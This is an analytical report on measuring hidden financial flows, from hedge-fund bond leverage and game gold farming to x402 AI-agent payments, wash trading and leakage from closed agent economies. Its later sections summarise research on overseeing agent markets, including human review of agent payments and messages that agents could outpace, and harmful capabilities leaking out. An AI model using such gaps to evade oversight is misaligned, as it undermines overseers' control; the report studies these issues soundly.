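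It chose leveraged trading in government bonds, especially the basis trade, for its first test. Suppose a hedge fund buys a bond for 100, using 2 of its own money and 98 borrowed through a repo, and sells a futures contract on the bond at a slightly higher price. If the price difference exceeds the cost of borrowing by 0.1, the fund earns 5% on its 2. If lenders suddenly demand more collateral, the fund may have to sell the bond quickly, and many funds doing so at once can disrupt the market. *Leveraged Bond Trades Need More Scrutiny for Risk, FSB Warns* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports an FSB estimate that hedge funds' cash borrowing through repos has reached about $3 trillion, although not all of it pays for basis trades.

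Authorities have some of this information. Most hedge funds that report do so quarterly, after a long delay and sometimes without a breakdown by currency. Family offices, which invest one rich family's money, usually don't report at all. A fund may also divide its borrowing among several prime brokers, the banks that lend to hedge funds and settle their trades. If it borrows 25 from each of four, no broker sees the full 100. Similarly, a supervisor may see only the positions a foreign fund takes in the supervisor's country.

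The FSB planned to publish its findings by mid-2026 but missed the deadline. In mid-November it was preparing a public consultation instead, according to Hedgeweek's *Global regulators target hedge fund leverage in sovereign bond markets*, citing Bloomberg. FSB consultations usually last 60 days, so the work will probably continue into 2027. An FSB spokesperson blamed the availability and quality of data and legal limits on collecting and sharing them, according to *The Financial Stability Board Is Preparing a Consultation on Measuring Hedge Fund* (2026), on the trade site HedgeCo.Net. *FSB may need help on hedge fund blindspots* (Wood, 2026) also identifies data-sharing rules as an obstacle.

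The delay is discouraging because the FSB had picked an area where progress should have been possible. It wanted an important, narrow subject with enough data to analyse. Activities with fewer records will probably take longer to measure. The task force was due to decide after the test whether to examine other areas. Hedgeweek reports that the task force's further work on private credit is unlikely to start before 2027, although the FSB published a separate study of private credit in May 2026.

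### The case for wider reporting

Requiring family offices to report would fill the gap that the collapse of Archegos exposed, but firms would have to pay for reporting systems and authorities would have to pay staff to check the results. Some authorities already lack the people or methods to use the data they have, so another form may add little.

Reporting duties can also push activity elsewhere. A firm that only minds the paperwork has less incentive to move than it would under a rule requiring it to hold more capital, but someone who profits from secrecy wants to avoid being reported at all. The exchange of bank data pushed some deposits to the United States but still greatly reduced Danish offshore evasion, so some avoidance is a poor reason to reject wider reporting.

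Collecting data from lenders could limit both problems. A family office can avoid a reporting duty that applies only to registered funds, but it still needs to borrow. If each of its four brokers reported an exposure of 25 under the same identifying code, a supervisor could add them up to 100 without asking the family office. Large brokers are also far fewer than funds and already have reporting systems. This would not work if the brokers reported to authorities in different countries that couldn't legally share clients' names, or if the borrower moved to a lender outside the system. Legal barriers to sharing data may therefore matter more than the number of reporting forms.

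Extending a reporting duty to new firms also breaks the statistical series. If reported lending rises from 100 to 130 in the year that new firms start reporting, statisticians need separate figures for the firms that already reported to know how much of the increase is growth.

### Publication delays

The table measures delay from the end of the period an estimate covers, and the estimate keeps ageing after publication. XBRL's *FSB annual report flags data gaps as nonbank finance risk rises* (2026) shows that the FSB's annual report of late March 2026 still used non-bank figures for 2024. These will be nearly two years old when the next monitoring report is due. The FSB took even longer to publish its figure of $16 trillion for repos backed by government bonds at the end of 2024, which came out on 4 February 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB warns of financial stability challenges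 in repo markets*.

The fastest sources in the table provide prices, which appear within weeks or on the same day. Estimates of amounts take at least three months, and most take about a year or longer. The American projection looks faster than the full tax gap estimate only because it relies on older audits.

| Estimate | Latest data | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate implied by bitcoin prices | Current day | Anyone can calculate it | None |
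| World Bank exchange rates for the Gambia | Start of May 2026 | 18 May 2026 | About 2 weeks |
| China's net errors and omissions | End of each quarter | Quarterly | Usually about 3 months |
| New York Fed analysis of US–China trade records | End of 2025 | Early May 2026 | About 4 months |
| FSB total for non-bank finance | End of 2024 | 16 December 2025 | Over 11 months |
| FSB total for government bond repos | End of 2024 | 4 February 2026 | 13 months |
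| British tax gap | April 2025 | 23 June 2026 | Under 15 months |
| FSB estimate of private credit | End of 2024 | May 2026 | Over 16 months |
| American tax gap, projection | End of 2022 | October 2024 | About 22 months |
| Global offshore wealth | End of 2023 | December 2025 | About 2 years |
| Capital flight from 30 African countries | End of 2022 | 2025 | 2 to 3 years |
| Global Financial Integrity's trade gaps | End of 2022 | 2026 | 3 to 4 years |
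| American tax gap, full estimate | End of 2016 | 2022 | About 6 years |

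## Game currencies sold for real money

An online game's servers log every transfer between players as it happens, so the operator has no reporting delay. But players also sell game currency and items for dollars, and operators have struggled for more than two decades to measure these sales because buyers pay outside the game.

In a typical sale, the buyer pays through a website. The seller's character then hands over the goods inside the game and receives nothing in return, so the operator's ledger records a gift. Most operators forbid this practice, known as real-money trading. *Challenges of Securing Massively Multiplayer Online Games* (2023) notes that because the payment goes unrecorded, security staff have to look for players with a history of suspicious trades.

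### An exchange rate for Norrath

The fantasy game EverQuest, launched in 1999, takes place in a world called Norrath, whose currency is the platinum piece. Sony, which owned the game, pressed eBay and other sites to close auctions of Norrathian goods, but the sales continued. In *Virtual Worlds* (2001), the economist Edward Castronova used the auction prices to value the game's economy in dollars.

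Across 616 currency auctions between May and September 2001, a platinum piece sold for an average of $0.01072. Castronova also surveyed 3,619 players about their characters' wealth and the hours they had played. Each extra hour went with 319 more platinum pieces, which gives a wage:

319 × $0.01072 = $3.42 an hour

Castronova estimated output using 651 auctions of whole characters. Characters rise through levels as they gain experience, and the auction prices implied that a level was worth about $13. Based on the survey, players were adding about $15,000 worth of levels every hour, or roughly $135 million a year.

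The best-known estimate put output per head in Norrath, the world of the online game EverQuest, at $2,266, level with Russia. That figure is total output divided by the roughly 60,000 people online at any moment, as if the same people played around the clock. Dividing by the game's 400,000 subscribers gives about $340.

The method also applies the price from a few sales to everything players produced. If many more players had tried to sell, the price would probably have dropped. The wage estimate has the same weakness. It also depends on the date, because the price of a platinum piece fell from $0.0133 in May to $0.0098 in September. The respondents were volunteers from fan websites, although Castronova weighted their answers to match the mix of characters in the game.

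Leakage is distinct from output, and there was much less evidence on it. On one Thursday, one website completed about $12,900 of sales. At that pace, annual sales would be $4.7 million, or 3.5% of output. Castronova considered this an underestimate because other sites existed, but he also couldn't confirm that winning bidders had paid.

### Estimates of the worldwide trade

Within a few years, businesses had taken over much of the selling. Many were "gold farms", mostly in China, whose staff played games to earn currency for sale. *Current Analysis and Future Research Agenda on "Gold Farming"* (Heeks, 2008) estimated the yearly trade in several ways.

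| Starting point | Calculation | Yearly trade |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of Western players | 20 million subscribers × $10 | $200 million |
| Spending per player on Sony's official exchange | 20 million × $46 | $920 million |
| The same spending as a share of subscriptions | 29% × $2.5 billion | $725 million |
| Low estimate of workers | 150,000 × $145 a month × 12 × 2 | $520 million |
| High estimate of workers | 400,000 × $145 a month × 12 × 2 | $1.4 billion |

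Sony's official exchange on two EverQuest II servers let players trade legally and safely, so they may have spent more than players elsewhere. The last two rows are based on an assumption that sales are twice the wage bill and on worker numbers guessed from scattered reports. Heeks settled on $500 million, with a likely minimum of $200 million and a possible total above $1 billion. In a later article, reprinted by the textbook site Pima Open, Heeks says the trade could easily have exceeded $1 billion in 2008–2009.

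Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist (2011), in *Knowledge Map of the Virtual Economy*, a report for the World Bank's infoDev programme, put it at $3.0 billion for 2009. Earlier researchers had added up sales on the main trading sites, but by then the market had split among too many sellers. Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist used player surveys instead:

trade = paying players × share who buy × yearly spending per buyer

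The last column of the table repeats their multiplication.

| | Players | Share who buy | Spending per buyer | Published result | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 7 million | 24% | $369 | $620 million | $620 million |
| Europe, North America, Japan | 30 million | 22% | $369 | $578 million | $2,435 million |
| China | 69 million | 25% | $87.50 | $1,510 million | $1,510 million |
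| Other developing countries | 15 million | 24% | $87.50 | $315 million | $315 million |
| Total | 121 million | | | $3.0 billion | $4.9 billion |

The published figure for Europe, North America and Japan is too low if buyers there spent $369 each. It matches spending of $87.50, the amount Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist assumed for developing countries. Correcting the figure raises the world total to $4.9 billion, but the $369 comes from a Korean survey and may not apply to other rich countries. American data that Heeks cites suggest about $45 a year, which would lower the total to $2.7 billion.

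Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist also note that players may hide purchases that could get their accounts closed, or forget what they spent. Both errors would make the estimate too low. In a study of gamblers, people's daily reports added up to almost 50% more spending than their reports for a whole month.

The sixfold difference between Heeks's $500 million and the later $3.0 billion comes from the number of players counted, so it isn't evidence that the trade grew sixfold in a year. Both estimates work out at about $25 per player. Heeks counted 20 million subscribers, while Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist counted 121 million paying players, many of them in Asian games that don't charge a subscription.

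### Gifts that look like sales

Game operators can recognise groups of sellers more easily than a single sale, which is hard to tell from a gift to a friend. *Crime Scene Re-investigation* (2017) describes how gold-farming groups divide the work: farmers collect items, merchants turn them into money, and bankers store it. Many accounts therefore send goods to a few, which makes a star shape in a diagram of who gives to whom.

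The farmers' accounts also earn a lot and spend little. Lee, Woo and colleagues (2018), in *No Silk Road for Online Gamers!*, measure this as:

(production − consumption) ÷ (production + consumption)

An account that produces 100 and consumes 90 scores 0.05, while one that consumes only 5 scores 0.90.

Lee and colleagues studied about 6 million trades made between April 2015 and June 2016 by more than 200,000 users of Lineage, a popular Korean game. They based their network analysis on one server out of fifty, where real-money trading seemed most active. An algorithm divided that server's users into communities that traded mainly among themselves. The researchers sorted the communities by the shape of their trading networks, then checked how many members the game company had banned for using bots, programs that play automatically.

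| Type of community | Share of trading users | Share of members banned |
|---|---|---|
| One giant network | 10.2% | 10.1% |
| Large stars | 37.0% | 65.6% |
| Small stars | 33.4% | 23.0% |
| Chains | 15.6% | 10.6% |
| Small isolated groups | 3.8% | 7.6% |

Lee and colleagues classed the stars and chains as sellers. If both columns cover the same users and bans identify the real sellers, flagging only the large stars would catch 69% of sellers, but 34% of the flagged users would not be sellers. Flagging the small stars and chains too would catch 96% of sellers, but 61% of the flagged users would not be sellers. This larger group includes 86% of everyone who traded, so a random selection of the same size would catch about 86% of sellers.

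Bans are an imperfect test, because a player can use a bot without selling anything, or sell without using a bot. For example, Lineage charges a duty on characters that use its shops more than 40 times a week, so some traders form chains, passing all their goods to another character when they reach the limit. Lee and colleagues concluded that these traders also sold for real money, but the company had banned them at about the same rate as ordinary players, so they may only have been avoiding the duty.

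The team also looked for evidence outside the game. It treated trades between sellers' communities and ordinary ones, about 5% of the total, as probable sales, and compared their weekly number with listings on two websites that dominated the Korean market. The correlation was 0.47, while other kinds of trade had almost no correlation with the listings. This is reasonable evidence that the method finds some real sales, but more than three-quarters of the weekly variation remains unexplained. Lee and colleagues couldn't calculate how many individual sales they had identified correctly, because the websites' users can't be matched to characters and buyers often buy only part of what a seller lists. Using cash prices from the websites, they valued the trade in Lineage currency at about $60 million a year, a quarter of the game's official sales in 2014.

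### What happened when RuneScape limited gifts

If currency sales look like gifts, an operator can try banning large gifts. In *Digging more into RMT*, the game designer Raph Koster discusses a proposal to let players keep trading but stop them from giving away large amounts of gold for nothing in return. Jagex, the British company behind RuneScape, tried this at the end of 2007.

Jagex's *Trade and Drop Changes* announced that players could give away no more than 3,000 gold pieces' worth of goods in a trade. The limit applied first to new accounts, which most sellers were using because Jagex had closed their old ones, and to everyone else from January. Jagex's *Unbalanced Trade Removal* then allowed paying members up to 30,000, depending on their progress in the game. Players could also use an official market, but only at prices within 5% of the going rate. This blocked a method that currency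 sellers used in World of Warcraft, where the buyer listed a cheap item at an inflated price and the currency seller bought it.

The limits were very tight. According to Heeks, 5 million gold pieces cost about $20 on outside websites in mid-2008, so a gift of 3,000 was worth about one cent. Delivering a $20 order in gifts of that size would have taken 1,667 trades.

Bots largely disappeared, but the real-money price of gold stayed near its old level and sales continued. Sellers logged in to the buyer's account and earned the gold there instead of handing it over. This left no transfer to detect, so a fall in suspicious gifts would have greatly overstated the fall in real-money trading.

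Heeks reasons that a successful crackdown should have made gold scarcer and more expensive, but the steady price is weak evidence that the crackdown failed. Demand may have fallen along with supply, since fewer people seemed to be playing, though some of the missing "players" were probably bots. Currencies in leading games had also lost about 75% of their dollar value on average between June 2005 and June 2008. Against that trend, a steady price could mean that supply had shrunk. Nobody published the volume of outside sales, which would have helped settle the question.

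Honest players also lost the ability to give valuable presents or fight for high stakes. Jagex had warned in *A Word About Our Updates* that it expected to gain neither money nor members. In a referendum three years later, more than 91% of over 1.2 million votes favoured restoring free trade and the old combat rules, according to WorthPlaying. Both returned by 1 February 2011, as Engadget's *RuneScape's wilderness PvP and free trade have returned* (2011) reported. Jagex later restricted gifts again, but only from new, free accounts, which its *Anti-Gold-Farming Measures* blamed for the vast majority of gold farming.

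Jagex also began to compete with the sellers by offering "bonds" for £3 each, which a player could exchange for two weeks' membership or trade for items in the game. MCV's *Jagex chokes RuneScape gold farmers with Bonds system* reports that the crackdown cut the wealth from gold farming by over 80%. Jagex could count only the farming it detected, so the true fall may have been smaller. Leakage also fell partly because Jagex now permitted one way of turning money into game goods, and some buyers switched to it.

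### Applying the methods to AI agents

Like a game's operator, the operator of a closed market for AI agents would have a complete ledger of transfers inside the market but couldn't see payments made outside it. One agent could give another 1,000 credits while the recipient's owner paid the giver's owner in dollars elsewhere. One-way transfers would again be worth examining, and an outside price for the credits would show that somebody was willing to pay for them.

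The comparison is weaker for labour. Gold farms paid wages, which limited how cheaply they could sell, whereas an agent's costs are mainly computing. But even then, human workers produced only part of the supply. An industry expert told Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist that bots produced half the currency retailers sold and hackers stole another fifth.

Speed matters more because agents could finish thousands of small transfers in minutes. Lee and colleagues analysed trades a week at a time, partly because players might pay on one day and collect on another, so the transfers could be over long before the analysis began. The number of agents could also make false alarms unmanageable. With 10 million honest agents, a test that wrongly flagged 1% of them would produce 100,000 cases to investigate.

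A game character that works all day, buys nothing and sends its earnings to a central account looks like part of a gold farm, but a company that runs 100 agents might set them all up that way for ordinary bookkeeping reasons.

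## Counting payments made by AI agents

x402, which the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025, is a protocol that lets software pay for web requests in stablecoins. Anyone can read the payment records, but they can't tell from them who controls a wallet or whether the buyer received anything. Game operators have the opposite problem, because they can see every transfer inside their games but not the payments made outside them. Because its records are public, x402 is the best current test of how well outsiders can measure trade by AI agents.

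Suppose an agent asks a server for a weather forecast. The server replies with a price and the code 402, which means "Payment Required". The agent signs an authorisation to pay the seller and repeats the request. A facilitator, usually a separate company, then relays the payment to the blockchain and pays the network fee. According to Galaxy, the facilitator never holds the money or controls the payer's wallet. But the blockchain lists the facilitator as the sender of the transaction, so a researcher has to read the signature to find the payer.

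*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that Chainalysis counted more than 138 million payments by the third quarter of 2026 on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed. The count was about 1,500 in mid-2025.

### Finding the payments

In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 280 days of transactions on the Base blockchain, from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. No transaction carries an x402 label, because the buyer and server communicate off the blockchain. The team could see only transfers of USDC, a dollar stablecoin, and the result depended heavily on which transfers they counted.

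| Rule | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Every USDC transfer sent by any address that ever relayed a signed authorisation | – | $42.3 billion |
| Every transfer with a signed authorisation | 140.3 million | $772 million |
| Only those relayed by a known x402 facilitator | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |

The team used the last rule and took its 30 facilitators from two lists that agreed on all but one. Moving from the second rule to the third removes less than 3% of the payments but 94% of the value, because other businesses use signed authorisations for much larger transfers.

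### When honest traders are also bots

Legitimate payments by AI agents can occur at all hours, in identical amounts and from many accounts with one source of funds, which are among the signs investigators usually use to tell wash trading from human trading. Agents work through the night, and a service that charges $0.001 a request receives thousands of identical payments. A company that manages wallets for its customers' agents may fill them all from one account. Investigators also cannot look for suspicious prices, because a simple payment has no order book to compare it with.

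Ling and colleagues test for value closure, meaning whether the money reaches anyone outside the payer's control or returns to the payer. Suppose someone puts $10 into each of 100 wallets. The wallets make 100,000 one-cent payments to a single address, which returns the $1,000 to the original funder. The blockchain shows 100,000 sales, but no outsider has received any money. If the same wallets had paid an unrelated data company, that company would have kept the money. The test still works when every trader is a program, because selling to bots doesn't require a seller to refund whoever financed them.

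Timing offers some supporting evidence. The team scored how much each payer's activity varied over the day, with 0 meaning a constant rate. The median was 0.79 for payers of advertised services and 0.08 for payers whose transactions were demonstrably fake. A genuine agent that runs on a schedule would also score near 0, so the team didn't use timing to classify payments.

### Three classes of payment

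To apply the test, the team worked out which wallets belonged together by grouping those that shared a funder or whose addresses ended in the same unlikely pattern. A shared funder counted only if it financed almost nobody outside the group. Otherwise, thousands of strangers who had withdrawn money from the same exchange would have formed one group.

| Class | Definition | Share of payments | Value |
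|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet pays itself, or no money ever leaves the group | 21.2% | $23.9 million |
| Internal | Payer and recipient are in the same group, but some money leaves it | 63.8% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed | The team found no link between payer and recipient | 15.0% | $12.8 million |

Most of the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves 27.1 million times in November 2025 and stopped within the same two seconds. The largest internal group, lnpay, had 337 wallets, each starting with $40 or $50. They made 31.6 million payments to one address, which returned 98.3% of the money it received to the funder. The team classed these payments as internal rather than fictitious because the remaining 1.7% did not go back. Because the team applied this strict standard, 21.2% is a minimum for the share of payments that were fictitious.

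Internal payments aren't necessarily fake, because a company may hold its customers' wallets and move money between them as those customers buy real services. The paper acknowledges this and doesn't claim that each group has a single owner, so its summary overstates the finding by describing 85% of payments as "operators settling among their own addresses". The grouping is fairly robust. Even if every group identified by shared funding alone were really a set of unrelated wallets, fictitious and internal payments would still make up 72.4% of the total.

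### Between $188,000 and $20.3 million

Subtracting the fictitious payments from the $44.1 million leaves $20.3 million, the most that could be independent trade. For the low end of the range, the team counted only unattributed payments to sellers in Coinbase's catalogue of x402 services, which came to $187,861. The upper figure is 108 times the lower one.

Two unknowns account for the gap. One is the $7.4 million of internal payments, which may or may not involve real customers. The other is about $12.6 million of unattributed payments to recipients outside the catalogue, who could be private services or the payers' own unlinked wallets. Sellers' delivery records would help more than analysing further blockchain transfers, which would settle only part of this because a transfer doesn't show whether a server delivered anything.

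The lower figure, $187,861, isn't a guaranteed minimum either. A seller could use an exchange to fund purchases from its own catalogue entry, and the team would probably find no link. The figure is better read as the amount with some positive evidence of independent trade.

The team also tried to narrow the range with statistical models. Seven people judged whether each of 500 payers looked genuine, and models trained on their decisions flagged 87.8% of the unattributed payers as behaving like fakes. The judges may have mistaken honest bots for fake traders, the problem the value-closure test was meant to avoid, so the team was right to leave this result out of its range.

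### The price of 136.7 million payments

Someone who wanted to reproduce the entire count would need money to send back and forth, but could keep it afterwards. The real expense would be network fees:

cost = number of payments × average fee

Ling and colleagues put the fee at about 0.26 cents a payment, or $355,583 in total, based on 39 transactions from one day in June. A larger sample of 612 transactions, spread across facilitators and months, gives about 0.1 cents a payment, or $142,996 in total. The lower estimate is probably better because its sample covers the months when most of the payments took place.

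Even that cost falls mainly on the facilitators. The lnpay group itself spent $6,917 on 31.6 million payments, which is the part of the money that didn't return to the funder. Services and promoters also benefit from high counts, because public rankings list services by completed payments and promoters of some cryptocurrencies cite payment volumes. These incentives and the low cost make payment counts unusually vulnerable to Goodhart's law.

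Changes in the count over time fit this explanation. In October 2025, 175,234 payers made an average of 23 payments each. By December, the number of payers had fallen to 46,791, and they averaged 920 payments each. When the largest facilitator introduced a fee on 1 January 2026, daily payments fell by about 684,000. Some of the biggest groups were also winding down that month, so the fee may not have caused the whole fall.

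### Rival filters

Several companies have published their own estimates, and most have a commercial interest in the subject. Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* compares three totals for the same 30 days. Bloomberg reported $24 million, using figures from the protocol's website, x402.org. Blockchain data from the analytics company Allium showed about $3 million, and a filter by another analytics company, Artemis, reduced this to $1.6 million. Levine is a partner at a16z crypto, an investment firm, and argues that the small figure matters less than the companies building for future growth. The $24 million is hard to believe because it would be more than half of what Ling and colleagues found on Base in 280 days.

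Artemis excludes payments by wallets that repeatedly trade with themselves or pass money in a circle. According to Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon*, Artemis keeps the detailed rules secret so that projects can't evade them. The filter flagged an average of 63.9% of transactions between November 2025 and February 2026, and the highest daily share was 90.2%. Secrecy may keep the filter working for longer, but it also prevents outsiders from checking it.

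A report that Visa commissioned with Artemis puts filtered x402 payments at $15.0 million across 109.6 million transactions up to 21 April 2026. Visa has an interest in several outcomes because it runs a card network, belongs to the x402 foundation and contributed to a competing protocol. The filter seems to let through much of the traffic that Ling and colleagues call internal. They found 20.5 million unattributed payments on Base, and adding all 49.5 million payments they counted on the Solana blockchain gives 70 million, well below the report's 109.6 million. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* gives a later Visa and Artemis figure of $19 million, with about 4,000 wallets responsible for some 90% of the spending.

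TRM Labs, which sells tools for monitoring cryptocurrency transactions, started with $52.7 million in payments on Base, Solana and Polygon. It removed wallets paying themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million (Hodge 2026, *Who's Actually Paying?*). The ten-buyer minimum removes small honest sellers, but a group like lnpay, with 337 wallets, would easily pass it unless TRM first worked out that the wallets belonged together.

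TRM then estimated how much of the remainder came from AI agents rather than ordinary scripts. Its looser test counted payers whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. They accounted for 7.5% of the remainder, or about $1.9 million. The stricter test also required activity over several months and either payments to more than one seller or an entry in a public register of agents, which reduced the share to 0.6%, or about $150,000. Both tests exclude agents that buy the same service at the same price every time. Registration is also poor evidence of a working agent. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that only 3% to 15% of entries, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file and a working service. TRM ends by calling for "agentic compliance", and a larger estimate would have suited its business better, so its small estimate is somewhat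 more credible.

Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) starts with the largest figure. Bitquery, which sells access to the data it used, counted every signed authorisation on five blockchains in August 2026. One contract for moving USDC between blockchains, unrelated to agents, accounted for 88% of the value. Restricting the count to known facilitators, as Ling and colleagues did, would probably have excluded that contract.

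Bitquery reports that agents moved a combined $57,000 or so on Base and Polygon in August, but its own details show that a single set of one-cent payments on Polygon accounts for that whole amount. One wallet on Base also made 13.2 million payments of about 0.7 cents over 52 days, totaling roughly $90,000. The August total for both networks was therefore probably nearer $100,000. Bitquery counts the identical one-cent payments as purchases by agents, whereas TRM would attribute them to a script.

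| Estimate | Coverage | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | $44.1 million | At most $20.3 million |
| Artemis, in Levine | 30 days in early 2026 | About $3 million | $1.6 million |
| Artemis, for Visa | May 2025 to April 2026 | – | $15.0 million |
| TRM Labs, in Hodge | Three blockchains, from May 2025 | $52.7 million | $25.6 million |
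| Bitquery | Five blockchains, August 2026 | $2.59 billion | About $57,000 as published |

These figures partly measure different things. Artemis and Ling et al. try to remove trade that isn't independent, while Bitquery and TRM's final tests are meant to identify agents. These aims differ because genuine payments don't always involve AI, and AI agents can make fake ones.

### Figures from late 2026

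*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 11.6 million payments worth $639,049 on Base in the 30 days to 3 August. It found 84,314 sellers and 16,892 buyers, and described an active market with a broad range of sellers. But it didn't filter out fake trading, and Bitquery's data for the same network make the range look much narrower. Of 80,642 sellers paid in July, 79,301 received fewer than ten payments, and only 4.6% of those received anything in August. The other 1,300 or so received ten or more payments, and roughly three-quarters of them were still trading a month later.

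The Chainalysis total of 138 million payments may also be older than it appears. Ling and colleagues had already counted 136.7 million by late June, and Jin and colleagues' figures suggest that Base was adding more than 11 million a month. The Chainalysis total must therefore date from early in the third quarter or use a narrower definition.

Chainalysis also found that new wallets now make their first payment a median of 18 minutes after receiving money, down from 73 days in late 2025. About 90% of qualifying active wallets receive more money within 30 days. Grigera Naón treats this as a sign that developers use agents for ongoing work. It may be, but a group that recycles its own money would also spend quickly and refill its wallets often. In one group that Ling and colleagues studied, the money came back 16 seconds after the wallet received it.

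By late October, ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, a tracker of agent payments, attributed 87% of the payments it had read to 446 addresses. It identified an agent behind only 584 of 39,843 payers. None of the estimates in the table includes the XRP Ledger, a blockchain for which Daodu (2026) reports a month's traffic in *AI Agents Made 8 Million Payments on the XRP Ledger*.

### Purchases by card

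Agents also buy things by card, and no public ledger records those purchases. Visa expects agents to use cards for larger purchases, such as flights, and stablecoins for very small ones. Visa says in its summary that the average x402 payment is a fraction of a cent, but its own totals imply about 14 cents. Cards would be uneconomic for either amount, because the standard American card fee is 2.9% plus 30 cents, according to Jin and colleagues.

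Visa's summary gives no count of agents' card purchases, which could easily exceed all their payments on the blockchain. If agents bought 100,000 airline tickets at $300 each, they would spend $30 million, more than TRM's filtered total for x402 since May 2025. The Machine Payments Protocol, a competing protocol to which Visa contributed, accepts payments both on and off the blockchain. *Agentic Payments*, a public dataset from Dune, covers only payments on the blockchain, so its total would fall if users switched to cards, even if agents spent just as much.

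## Early signs of leakage from a closed AI agent economy

Anyone can send or receive money over x402, so it has no boundary for value to leak across. Some researchers would prefer much of the trade between AI agents to take place within a boundary. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) defines a sandbox economy as a set of linked digital markets where AI agents transact with one another.

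### Boundary and gateways

Sandbox economies differ in origin and permeability. People may design one, or it may grow up unplanned as companies put agents to work. Permeability is how much the sandbox and the human economy affect each other. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect an unplanned and highly permeable economy unless somebody intervenes, and they worry that a crash among agents could then spread to ordinary markets. But they accept that a fully sealed economy would be useless, because its value comes from what agents do for people outside.

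One of the paper's suggestions is a special currency for agents. Suppose two personal assistants want the same hotel room for their users. The assistant that gets the room pays credits to the other, which can spend them on a request that matters more to its own user. Owners might exchange credits for ordinary money at a gateway, with some human oversight. The paper also discusses proposals for community currencies that ban such exchange or set a low limit on it.

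A limit on exchange, like a currency control, gives owners a reason to privately sell credits they can't redeem. The operator can close its own gateway, but it can't stop two owners from paying each other through a bank. *Virtual Agent Economies* similarly calls permeability a collective property that no single actor controls.

Leakage from such an economy can take three forms:

- Value leaks when credits change hands for money outside the gateway, as game currencies do.
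- Work leaks when agents use the market's computing to serve outside customers, who pay the agents' owners directly.
- Influence leaks when events inside change decisions outside, or when an outsider's payment changes what an agent does inside. An agent's forecast could move a real share price without any credits changing hands.

Accounting can reveal leaked value and work, but it reveals much less about influence, which need not involve a payment. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) focuses mainly on dangerous influence. Its "leakage problem" is that every channel that makes the market useful could also let harmful capabilities out. The paper proposes routing data through vetted interfaces and having people check code, payments and messages before these affect the outside world, but it acknowledges that agents could produce more output than people can check.

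### Indicators that researchers have proposed

*Distributional AGI Safety* lists several warning signs, including a sudden rise in how often agents trade, one group taking an unusual share of resources, and rapid creation of new tools. It also proposes checking for circular payments and for price-fixing among supposedly independent agents. These signs are suited to detecting crashes, collusion and sudden jumps in collective ability, but an owner could quietly sell 10,000 credits for dollars without triggering any of them.

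Few practical tests exist. The closest is a trial in which the UK AI Security Institute worked with the Bank of England. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, counted public servers that offer tools to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Servers with payment tools rose about 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Over the same period, the number of all public agent tools rose about 36-fold. One figure counts servers and the other counts tools, but the comparison suggests that payment tools grew roughly in line with agent tools overall.

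The trial measured what agents could do. It doesn't show whether any agent has used a public payment tool to pay someone, and it leaves out private tools. Stein warns that the method will stop being useful if agents start building their own tools as they need them. Stein proposes that financial authorities track agents' share of all transactions, their concentration in particular markets or periods, correlations in their behaviour, and early signs of stress in payment systems, but none of these measures would distinguish leakage from permitted payments.

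Simulations could provide better tests, because the researcher would know the true amount of leakage. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) cites a 2025 simulation by Lazebnik and Shami in which informal work and tax evasion emerged when language models made decisions under an enforcement system that learned. But *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) points out that most economic simulations of agents are small, and many have only two agents and fixed rules of interaction. For real economies, *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) notes that there are no global data yet on which tasks people delegate to AI or how complete the audit logs are.

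### Why a balanced ledger is not enough

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) describes a closed economy of 100 language-model agents in a simulated tourist district of Pokhara, Nepal. The agents earned wages, ran businesses and bought food. Money could enter or leave only through two recorded outside accounts. Across 91 runs, the total in the system matched the sum of the agents' balances at all 41,328 hourly readings.

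A perfectly balanced ledger is good evidence of careful bookkeeping, but it isn't evidence that nothing has leaked. When one agent transfers 10,000 credits to another, the total stays the same whether the transfer was a gift, a wage or one side of a sale for dollars. An operator can therefore detect leakage only by comparing the ledger with records of something other than credits.

Such comparisons can also mislead. Regmi and colleagues also compared two counts of tokens, the pieces of text companies use to meter language model use. One came from a running counter and the other from a log of individual calls. The counts disagreed in 18 of the 91 runs, although nobody had diverted any computing. All 18 used the same model, which sometimes produced malformed output that the counter included and the log left out.

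### Six comparisons

The comparisons in the table adapt methods from currency markets, customs, tax audits, online games and x402. No published study appears to have tested any of them on leakage from a closed agent economy. The speeds are rough estimates.

| Comparison | Calculation | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside price of credits | (official price − outside price) ÷ official price | Same day |
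| Computing and paid work | computing used ÷ normal computing per credit − credits paid for tasks | Hours to a day |
| Gateway and outside records | payments in the gateway's records − payments in the bank's records | Days |
| Random inspection | accounts with outside payments ÷ accounts inspected | Weeks |
| One-way transfers | transfers with nothing recorded in return ÷ all transfers | Days to weeks |
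| Value ending with outside parties | credits redeemed − credits earned or bought through recorded channels | On redemption |

Resold access to AI models provides the closest existing example of an outside price. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes a network of resellers that sells access in China despite American AI companies' restrictions on who may use their models. In *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, The Information reports an occupant's claim that six of the roughly 30 tenants in one Beijing office building are in this business.

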